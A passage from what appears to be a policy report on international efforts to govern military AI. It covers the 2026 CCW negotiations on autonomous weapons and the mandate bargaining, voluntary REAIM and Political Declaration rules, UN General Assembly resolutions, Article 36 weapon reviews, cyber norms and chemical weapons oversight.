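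The longest argument has been about human control. Some states say that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control", the phrase that supporters of a treaty usually prefer. Bruun and colleagues cite as an example a draft protocol that Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and eleven other states proposed in 2023. Bruun and colleagues take this view to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human, which would rule out a drone that searches for hours on its own. Other states say that the necessary involvement depends on the context, as eleven European states, including France and Germany, did in a 2025 paper. On that view, a sailor who switches on a ship's missile defences in an empty sea may have exercised enough control, while an officer who sends a drone over a town has to exercise far more.

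In den Bosch tried to bridge the gap with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states accepted it, and most agreed that the level of control needed depends on the context. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether control would be necessary during design and deployment as well as use. The phrase does not rule out any particular weapon. It allows the six-hour flight over a desert and probably forbids it over a city, but two governments applying it in good faith could disagree about a suburb.

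### Whether the law already requires human control

Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment, though only by implication. Their case can build on the expert group's agreement that the law's duties fall on states and people, never on machines. Before an attack, someone must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which depends on the circumstances at that place and time. If a machine picks the target hours later and nobody has considered the circumstances it will meet, nobody has performed this duty, even if the strike is accurate. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) accordingly treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement.

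The United States accepts human control and judgment as useful guidance for complying with the law, but denies that they are legal requirements in themselves. On this view, a commander must make sure that an attack spares civilians as the law requires, and supervision is one way to do so.

If the loitering drone flies its full six hours without radio contact and destroys only launchers, the attack may still be unlawful under the Austrian position, because no human assessed the conditions in the sixth hour. It is probably lawful under the American position if the army had good reason to expect that the drone would destroy only launchers.

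If existing law already implies human control, the duty binds every state now, including those that will never join a new treaty. Otherwise, control is only guidance, and a treaty would have to create the duty, which would bind only the parties. The more firmly supporters of a treaty say that the law already requires control, the easier it is for opponents to reply that no new rules are needed. Supporters' best answer is that the duty gives civilians little protection if a leading military power denies it exists, and that a treaty would at least settle the matter among its parties.

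The December draft leaves open whether the law requires human control. It says that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and that states "should" take the measures it lists to provide it. Austria can read "needed" as a statement of the law, while the United States can read "should" as advice.

### From the draft to the Review Conference

At informal consultations in January 2026, some participants complained that the text no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that In den Bosch urged delegations not to bring new ideas. He had only until the autumn to finish. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding instrument, but In den Bosch told reporters in March that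 states would realistically miss it, according to ThePrint. He opened the last session by reminding delegates that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (UN transcript, 2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the result an important step, while campaigners accused leading countries of stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report keeps several of the limits, according to documents the United Nations published for the Review Conference: states should use the weapons under a responsible human command and restrict the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. Some wording is softer. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the weapon could be deactivated in time, but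 the September report limits this to what is feasible.

The prohibitions did worse. In August the ICRC had asked states to keep the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. It had also objected that the latest draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. After the session it reported that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. It judged that the group had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. That judgment is harsh on the limits that survived but fair about the prohibitions, without which the two-tier proposal is much weaker.

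The report then went to the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, where the parties had to decide what the expert group should do next. In September 2025 Brazil had already said on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the draft, though their statement left open whether the instrument should be binding. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) now proposed negotiating a binding protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion.

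In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, offered a slower timetable. The United States wanted a non-binding text, arguing that states could revise it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
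| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted a one-year deadline. It warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Jurist reported that, midway through the conference, the campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

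### The overnight bargaining

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final hours. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Its account of the outcome agrees with other reports, but much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and for some of the steps it is the only detailed source.

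Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but Schialer's proposal still had the support of a clear majority. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions overnight. The proposal became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions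 and restrictions". By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, but by his account Russia made the last refusals. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had openly opposed a binding outcome before the conference, so Russia's objections meant it did not have to block the text alone.

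### The mandate and the opposing readings of it

The mandate directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. According to the United Nations' final document, the instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs to be codified and developed. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties also endorsed the elements that the group had agreed in September. The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

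Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported. Their case rests on a comparison with the previous mandate, which required only "a set of elements of an instrument". The group must now write the instrument itself and, for the first time, state whether it should be legally binding.

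The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it thought the support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), his institute called on states to take the issue elsewhere.

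The optimists are right that a draft instrument is further along than a list of elements. But the critics have the better argument on legal force, because the group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The same rule would have let any of the seven states reject the weak mandate, as Stop Killer Robots had urged. None did, presumably because they thought it was better than having no mandate.

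Supporters who lose patience could use other procedures. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that Article 8 of the Weapons Convention lets a majority of the parties, at least 65 of the 128, call a conference to consider a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the Convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states in 2025 still thought the Convention was the best place for the work. But Belgium warned in October 2026 that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the Convention.

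## The case for voluntary rules on military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most military AI, including targeting software such as Maven. The Netherlands, South Korea and their partners want voluntary rules that cover the whole field. They have pursued these through the REAIM summits and a yearly resolution in the UN General Assembly, and the Dutch and South Korean governments also endorsed the US-led Political Declaration of 2023. The rules focus more on safety than on disarmament. They deal with how an army tests a system, trains its users and switches it off when it does not work as intended.

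### Why the sponsors prefer voluntary rules

It would be hard to cover military AI with a single ban, because the same software can do very different jobs. An air force could use one image-recognition model to find cracks in engine blades, survivors of a shipwreck and tanks to bomb. Banning the model would also stop the inspections and rescues, while a ban only on targeting would do nothing about a missed crack that brings down an aircraft. Rules on testing and training apply to all these uses, and armed forces can apply them more strictly where a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

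Armed forces are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Much of the Political Declaration comes from the Pentagon's own rules. Its provision on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways closely follows an ethical principle the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020, and a Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. American officers therefore already had ways to carry out these provisions, but the Declaration also committed the United States to little that the Pentagon did not already require.

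In Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry giving a personal view, argues that UN disarmament bodies exist to restrict weapons, which defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly find unpalatable. Ong wants the officials who buy and use these systems to join the talks, so that governments can work together on matters such as testing. If the UN cannot manage this, Ong suggests using defence conferences such as the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting in Singapore. Delegates there discussed threats to undersea infrastructure in 2025, and a year later a group of countries launched an initiative on guiding principles for protecting it. Undersea infrastructure was probably an easier subject than military AI, since a navy can help to guard a cable without revealing how its weapons choose targets.

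The sponsors have not ruled out a treaty. Introducing the 2025 resolution, the Dutch delegate proposed "a gradual step by step approach" and said that states should define the endpoint together as their understanding grew, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Voluntary rules have become law before. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued guidelines on how states should tell one another about radioactive releases that cross borders. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states adopted a convention on the subject in just five months. The disaster created the political will, and negotiators could work from the existing guidelines.

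Shared practice can also become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. For that to happen, states must generally follow the practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. Voluntary texts are poor evidence of that belief. An army that follows the Political Declaration and tests its software for twenty years may do so only because it thinks testing is sensible.

### What an army would have to do

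The Political Declaration is the most specific of the voluntary texts. The United States presented a first version at the Hague summit in February 2023 and released the final one that November. Endorsing states say that their armed forces should take ten measures, of which these matter most for safety:

- **Testing:** The army tests a system's safety, security and effectiveness for its defined uses and throughout its life. If the system keeps learning, the army checks that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.
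- **Training:** The people who use a system, or approve its use, understand its limits well enough to judge when to rely on it. The training should also counter automation bias.
- **Records:** Defence staff can audit the data, methods and design behind a system.
- **Disengagement:** The army can detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.
- **Senior review:** Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences, including weapons.

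The remaining measures include legal reviews and steps to reduce unintended bias.

The REAIM documents are broader. In the Call to Action from The Hague, governments agreed that humans should remain responsible for decisions made with military AI and invited one another to write national strategies. The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 Seoul summit, added that the relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace how a system produces its outputs. According to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the recommendations from A Coruña in February 2026 call on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. They also encourage clear chains of command and, where security allows, exchanges of information about national oversight.

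#### One artillery program under the Declaration

Suppose an army buys software that tracks incoming shells by radar, locates the gun that fired them and recommends where to return fire. A person orders each shot, so rules on autonomous weapons would not apply.

Under the Declaration, the army first writes down that the software is for locating guns in open country. It tests the software on radar data from that kind of terrain and tries to fool it with false echoes. A deputy minister sees the error rates before approving the purchase. Officers learn in training that the estimates are less accurate near tall buildings.

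Six months later the supplier sends an update. The new version is three seconds faster, but in the army's tests it sometimes shows a gun on the wrong side of a street. The army can reject the update or forbid its use in towns. If it has already installed the update and shells begin to land in the wrong place, the commander can switch the software off and go back to the old method. Because the army has kept records, investigators can later find the radar track, the software version, what the software recommended and which officer accepted the recommendation.

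All this would prevent some accidents and help explain others. But the Declaration sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for the officer to check a recommendation. One army might allow her ten minutes and another ten seconds, and both could claim to comply. The looseness is partly deliberate, because the same ten measures must also suit software that orders spare parts.

#### Nuclear weapons

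The February 2023 version of the Declaration also said that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States left this out of the final version. The Seoul Blueprint included a similar commitment. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution in December 2025 demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. In the First Committee, Russia and the United States had opposed both this resolution and the one on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The voluntary approach has therefore had the most trouble with AI in nuclear command, where failure would be most damaging.

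### Support from The Hague to A Coruña

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Recommendations, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

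China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Ermert reports that only 35 of the 80 states signed at A Coruña. The signatories still included several countries with large arms industries, such as Britain, France, Germany and South Korea.

The texts became more demanding, which may explain why China endorsed only the most general of the four. It does not explain the choices of the United States, which wrote the most specific text itself and stopped endorsing such documents only after its change of administration in 2025. The summits may also have mattered less to some governments once the UN had taken up the subject. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN process as more formal and more inclusive of states than the summits. A government that did not sign in Spain in February could still take part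 in Geneva in June.

#### The commission's "Responsible by Design"

At the Hague summit, the Dutch government also announced a commission of experts on military AI, which published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report's main recommendation is that states and companies build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keep to them throughout its life. The commission counts operators and procedures as part of the system, along with the software, and wants humans to stay responsible for what the system does.

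Some safeguards are difficult to add after a system is built. For example, if engineers build artillery software without a log of its inputs, a rule requiring traceable outputs will not help investigators after an accident. The recommendation therefore places the greatest demands on companies, although governments endorse REAIM texts.

HCSS, a Dutch research centre that served as the commission's secretariat, presented the findings to diplomats alongside the First Committee's session that autumn. It hoped the report would give diplomats a common base of technical, military, legal and ethical knowledge. The report has no formal standing at the UN, so its influence depends on whether governments use its advice.

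### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea brought a draft resolution on military AI to the UN in October 2024. Its 22 sponsors included the United States, Brazil, Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore, according to UN Office for Disarmament Affairs documents. The General Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239, which led to Secretary-General Guterres's report.

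The main proposal in the next resolution, 80/58, was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to Ong's account in Small Wars Journal, delegations carefully limited even this. Several asked what they were agreeing to. Few liked a suggestion to hold a series of webinars, and delegations settled on the word "exchanges", which seemed broad enough for nearly all of them to accept. Some wanted confirmation that the meeting would not prejudge their future positions, and one wanted assurance that it would have no official status. The only required product was a factual summary.

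The extra cost was also modest. The UN Secretariat estimated it at $77,600, mostly for conference services such as interpretation into six languages, according to UN Transcripts.

The sponsors had hoped that such a small request would win over the major powers, and other delegations were still making that case to them in the last days before the committee's vote. The United States repeated that it did not want to over-regulate AI or help govern it through the UN. The United Nations reported that Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in the full Assembly in December 2025. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, although it had not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint a year earlier. Perhaps it found three days of talks easier to accept than a list of practices for its armed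 forces.

### The June 2026 exchanges

The exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June, were the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. The official agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), opened with a session to establish "a shared baseline" and an overview of Guterres's report. Over thirteen sessions, participants discussed the stages of a system's life cycle, then nuclear, cyber, chemical and biological risks, escalation, and the gap between advanced militaries and the rest.

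Possible rules got much less time. The Assembly had asked states to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", according to UNODA, but the agenda gave the session on normative proposals only one hour, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). Klare reports that participants considered a ban on AI in targeting, a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, and exchanges of information. Many also wanted humans to make all decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. With Russia against any binding rules, participants reached no consensus, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session.

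The United States was absent, and Joris and colleagues say that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part either. These absences matter more for voluntary rules than for a campaign to ban a weapon. Campaigners can draft a ban without the states that use the weapon, as they did with landmines, and hope to shame those states later. The sponsors' method depends on armed forces comparing their practices, but the US military, which had just used Maven in Iran, was not there in June to describe its own.

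The exchanges had another use for states with less technology. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a paper based on remarks to the meeting, argues that military AI creates risks that no state can manage alone. These risks can arise from how software, suppliers, military doctrine and human operators interact in a crisis. On this view, a state that teaches another country's officers to test software is partly protecting itself. The rocket-launch crisis imagined earlier in this report would have been less likely if state B had helped state A test its warning system, though few rivals would allow each other such access.

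### The proposal for a structured dialogue

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea, with the support of 171 states. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. It still needed the full Assembly's approval.

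Moving from a report to informal exchanges to a structured dialogue fits the step-by-step approach that the sponsors described in 2025. States have been asked to do slightly more at each step. But even a well-organised dialogue would let them compare practices without obliging them to adopt any, and the states that stayed away in June could stay away again.

In October 2026 UNIDIR announced its own forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, although UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News. The forum belongs to a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, which Geiss said had received money from Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Russia and the United States voted against the General Assembly's exchanges on the subject, but they may find a research institute less threatening because its meetings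 do not lead to resolutions.

### Objections to the wording

Critics of the resolutions most often complain that the main terms are undefined. In the 2025 debate recorded by UN Transcripts, Belarus said that the draft lacked clear definitions and failed to distinguish between fields such as conventional and chemical weapons. Iran called "responsible application" an ambiguous notion that reflected "a selective and restrictive tendency", and insisted that a few countries must not monopolise the technology. Russia objected that the draft required responsible use to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, and that humanitarian law contains no such criteria. It called the whole concept "an exclusively Western approach".

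The charge of vagueness is largely fair. "Appropriate" recurs throughout the Political Declaration, and armies can satisfy it with very different amounts of testing or oversight. The sponsors can reply that loose wording lets more governments join. The Dutch delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches. A small army with no AI programme can endorse "appropriate testing" now and work out the details when it buys an AI system. The loose wording becomes a defect only if nobody ever works out the details, and so far no REAIM text has included a common testing standard.

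The charge that the West wrote these rules is weaker. It fits the Political Declaration, which drew on the Pentagon's work, but China endorsed the Hague text, and the resolution's sponsors in 2024 came from five continents. When the committee voted separately on the two paragraphs that Russia said contained the concept of responsible use, only two states opposed keeping either one.

Russia also argued that the draft exaggerated the risks, because AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. But the sponsors do not deny the benefits, and the exchanges were supposed to cover opportunities as well as challenges. Testing is also how an army would find out whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people.

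### Objections about human rights and companies

Human rights campaigners think the texts are too narrow. Joris and colleagues, of ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, found that the June exchanges concentrated on humanitarian law and mentioned rights such as privacy only in passing. For example, they say military systems may rely on facial recognition, biometric registers and records of people's movements obtained through mass surveillance, but participants mostly treated this data as a neutral technical input. An army could therefore test a target-recognition system thoroughly and train its operators well, even though the system was built from records the army had no right to collect. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) made recommendations to the meeting on these issues.

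Joris and colleagues acknowledge that resolution 80/58 says human rights law applies to military AI and that most delegations agreed. They attribute part of the imbalance to the setting, since the UN's disarmament office organised the meeting and most invited speakers specialised in humanitarian law. Stronger language could lose the sponsors support, though perhaps not much. Russia called it counterproductive to say that human rights law applies to military AI at all, and Iran thought it premature to claim that international law fully applies. But both had already declined to support the text, and only one state voted against the paragraph affirming that the law applies.

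Joris and colleagues suggest building on rules that states have already accepted for AI in general, such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a 2024 General Assembly resolution. In that resolution, states called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR made a similar case at the exchanges. But governments accepted many of those rules on the understanding that their armed forces would be exempt. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave out national defence, and the 2024 resolution covers only AI in the non-military domain. The principles could still be a useful model, but states would have to agree to them again for their armed forces.

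The same three campaigners criticise the neglect of companies, which build the models and often maintain the systems that armies use. An official who signs the Political Declaration can promise that the army will test its software, but the supplier may control the training data and the timing of updates. Governments can deal with part of this problem through their contracts. The artillery buyer, for example, could require the supplier to announce every update and wait for the army to test it. ABC News reports that UNIDIR is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry, meant to follow international law and protect human rights. Joris and colleagues want more, including human rights requirements in public procurement, which would bind any company that wanted the contract.

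### Objections about duplication

Russia and Belarus also argued that the UN did not need another series of meetings. Both cited the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members and already had new technologies on its agenda, and Belarus also cited the expert group on autonomous weapons. Russia said the commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. It expected the new meetings to resemble the May 2025 talks on autonomous weapons in New York, where, it said, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

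The expert group is not a real alternative, since its mandate does not cover decision-support systems or logistics. The Disarmament Commission is more plausible, but it works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked any recommendation, and saving $77,600 is a small reason to accept that. Russia was partly right to predict repetition, since the June meeting settled little. But the exchanges were open to states and also to companies, academics and campaigners, whose involvement Russia had also opposed.

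The objection is stronger when it comes from governments that support the aim. A small foreign ministry that wants to follow military AI may have to send people to REAIM summits, the expert group, the First Committee and now UNIDIR's forum. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, propose letting the UN exchanges grow into a single forum on military AI and related issues. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together. A single forum would save diplomats some travel, but it would not by itself give the United States a reason to attend.

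## The case for relying on existing law and agreements

Some governments argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons and new voluntary rules are unnecessary because existing law already governs what armies do, whatever tools they use. The ban on attacking civilians does not name particular weapons, so it applied to guided missiles as soon as armies had them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons in 1996, when it said that humanitarian law covers past, present and future weapons. On this view, a commander who bombs a school on a computer's advice is subject to the same rules as one who bombs it after misreading a map.

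Existing law already binds states, while a new treaty would take years and bind only those that joined. Rules written for one technology can also have bad results. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer fraud law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. He thinks AI mostly speeds up or changes activities that the law already covers and does not call for a complete overhaul of regulation. But he finds some gaps. Maritime law, for example, long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so it has to be amended before ships can sail without crews.

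### Which governments make the argument

Russia makes the argument most fully. In its submission to Guterres, printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), it finds "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI-based weapons or for updating the law. It wants states to apply the existing rules in good faith and choose their own forms of human control. Yet the controls it lists include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, much the same as those in the expert group's draft, so Russia seems to object mainly to others setting the limits.

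India also says that humanitarian law applies fully to military AI. But unlike Russia, which treats current law as enough, India supports collective efforts to regulate military AI "appropriately", provided that the rules address uses rather than the technology and take existing obligations into account.

Israel's submission is more practical. It recommends legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and care by the people who build and use the systems. Much of this matches the Political Declaration, which Israel had recently endorsed. The submission proposes a gradual approach and does not argue that the law rules out further guidance.

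The United States sent no submission. According to Bruun and colleagues, it told the Security Council in September 2025 that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses. That is an objection to international institutions, and a government could hold it while believing that existing law has gaps. Some states in the expert group argued that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons, but Bruun and colleagues do not name them.

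Iran disagrees with all four and thinks it is too early to say that international law fully applies to AI. It told Guterres that the law might have to adapt and that it would prefer binding agreements, whereas Russia wants no new law.

### How a state reviews a new weapon

Existing law includes a procedure for dealing with new technology. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia has joined the Protocol. The United States, India and Israel have not, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

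The Article does not say how to carry out a review. For the loitering drone that hunts rocket launchers, the reviewers would probably proceed as follows:

1. They establish what they are reviewing, which includes the drone, its warhead, its recognition software and the army's plans for it. They consider its normal or expected use, since an army can misuse almost any weapon.
2. They look for a rule that bans this kind of weapon outright. The bans on poison and blinding lasers, for example, do not affect a drone with an explosive warhead.
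3. They apply the general rules. They ask whether the warhead would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether the army can aim the drone at a military target and limit its effects. For the second question they need test results for the software.
4. They check the state's other legal obligations, such as those on the environment and human rights. If no specific rule applies, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, an old clause in the law of war. Indonesia relies on this clause for military AI, while Russia denies that it can justify a restriction by itself.
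5. They approve the drone, reject it or attach conditions, such as using it only in open country. The army then has to put those conditions into its manuals and training.

The state does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

A review covers the weapon and its expected use, so it cannot prevent every unlawful attack. If the preliminary American account of the strike on the school in Minab is right, the causes were an outdated record and poor supervision, which a review of the cruise missile would not have found. But the law covered the strike, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify their target. Supporters of existing law can fairly say that a new rule would have added little to that duty.

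### Where AI strains the review

An artillery shell stays the same after it passes a review, but the supplier may retrain the drone's software every month. A new version might recognise more launchers but also mistake more buses for them. Lawyers generally accept that a significant modification requires a new review, but states have not agreed on which software changes are significant. Indonesia wants reviews at every stage from procurement to evaluation.

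One practical answer would be to approve the drone together with a fixed set of tests, and to send any update that scores worse on those tests back to the lawyers. This would not work for software that keeps learning in flight, because nobody would have tested the version that carries out the attack.

Testing has limits even when the software stays the same. Suppose the drone makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 1 percent. The army can therefore be fairly confident that the drone errs less than once in a hundred attempts. To show with the same confidence that it errs less than once in ten thousand, the army would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

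Those figures hold only for conditions like those of the trials. They don't measure performance in smoke or snow, or against an enemy who disguises launchers as buses. The spread of artillery shells is also statistical, but the physics doesn't change from one place to another. Humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, so two honest reviewers could reach different decisions from the same results. Russia recommends realistic tests throughout a system's life and a way for the operator to stop a mission in an emergency. These precautions are sensible, but they imply that one approval before deployment is not enough.

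Decision-support software raises a different problem because it may not be a weapon. Maven recommends targets, and a person orders the strike. Article 36 defines neither "weapon" nor "method", so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers such software. One might compare Maven to a map or a pair of binoculars, which do not undergo legal review. Another might reply that software that helps an army strike 1,000 targets in a day has changed how the army fights, and is therefore part of a "method of warfare".

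Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its submission recommends steps such as legal reviews for all "military AI capabilities". These reviews would cover more than Article 36 of the Protocol clearly requires, although they would be voluntary.

### The cyber norms and the Global Mechanism

States can also add AI to the agenda of agreements they already have. In cyberspace, the main agreement is a set of eleven voluntary norms that a UN group of experts proposed in 2015. They ask each state to do the following:

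- **Avoid harm:** not damage another country's critical infrastructure, not attack its computer emergency teams, and not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts.
- **Protect systems:** secure its own critical infrastructure, protect the supply chain for digital products, and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.
- **Cooperate:** answer requests for help, share information about criminals and terrorists, and work with others on stability in general.
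- **Act with restraint:** consider all the relevant information after an incident, and respect human rights online.

None of the norms mentions AI, but most apply whether or not a state uses it. A state that uses malware to shut down a foreign power station breaks the norm on critical infrastructure, even if a language model wrote the malware.

The UN working group on cybersecurity took a similar approach in its final report, adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025. According to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), states agreed that technologies are neutral in themselves. They noted that AI models had made malicious activity easier, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and that AI systems and their training data had to be kept secure. These remarks appear in the chapter on threats, and none of the recommendations mentions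 AI.

Another passage could matter more for AI companies, although it is about digital products in general. It encourages manufacturers to put security ahead of releasing products quickly. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean considered the consensus a breakthrough, given how deeply states disagreed, but thought they had weakened the language on putting the norms into practice.

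The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is permanent and meets for two weeks a year, one for all states to debate the whole subject and one for smaller thematic groups. At the first full session in July 2026, delegations described AI as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically and helps attackers with few resources, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. There were also requests not to duplicate other UN talks on AI. One thematic group, led by Australia and Egypt, will study how new technology affects threats to critical infrastructure.

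The Mechanism can therefore discuss AI without a new mandate. Unlike the UN's AI bodies, it can consider both civilian and military software. It could discuss a hacking agent that an army had built on a commercial model, which the civilian and military talks would each cover only in part. However, if delegations take the warning about duplication too seriously, they may leave AI to forums that cannot deal with all of it.

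### Chemical and biological weapons

The case for existing law is strongest for chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. A nerve agent designed by an AI model is therefore illegal as soon as anyone makes it to use as a weapon. According to the United Nations, contributors to Guterres's report made the same point about using AI to develop biological weapons.

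The remaining question is how to apply these bans. In October 2024, Morocco and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held a conference in Rabat on the benefits and risks of AI for the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2025). On the advice of the OPCW's scientific board, its head then set up a temporary working group on AI, which began work on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

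The group's subjects included the use of AI to predict and produce chemicals, the reliability of data, and training. It also asked what people could now do that was impossible before, and what signs might reveal misuse, according to OPCW (2026). Its report, dated 3 March 2026, runs to more than 120 pages, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The report is scientific advice, so states would decide on any change to the convention or to inspections. Inspections already have a clear weakness, because inspectors rely heavily on lists of known chemicals, and a newly designed poison can be illegal without appearing on any of them.

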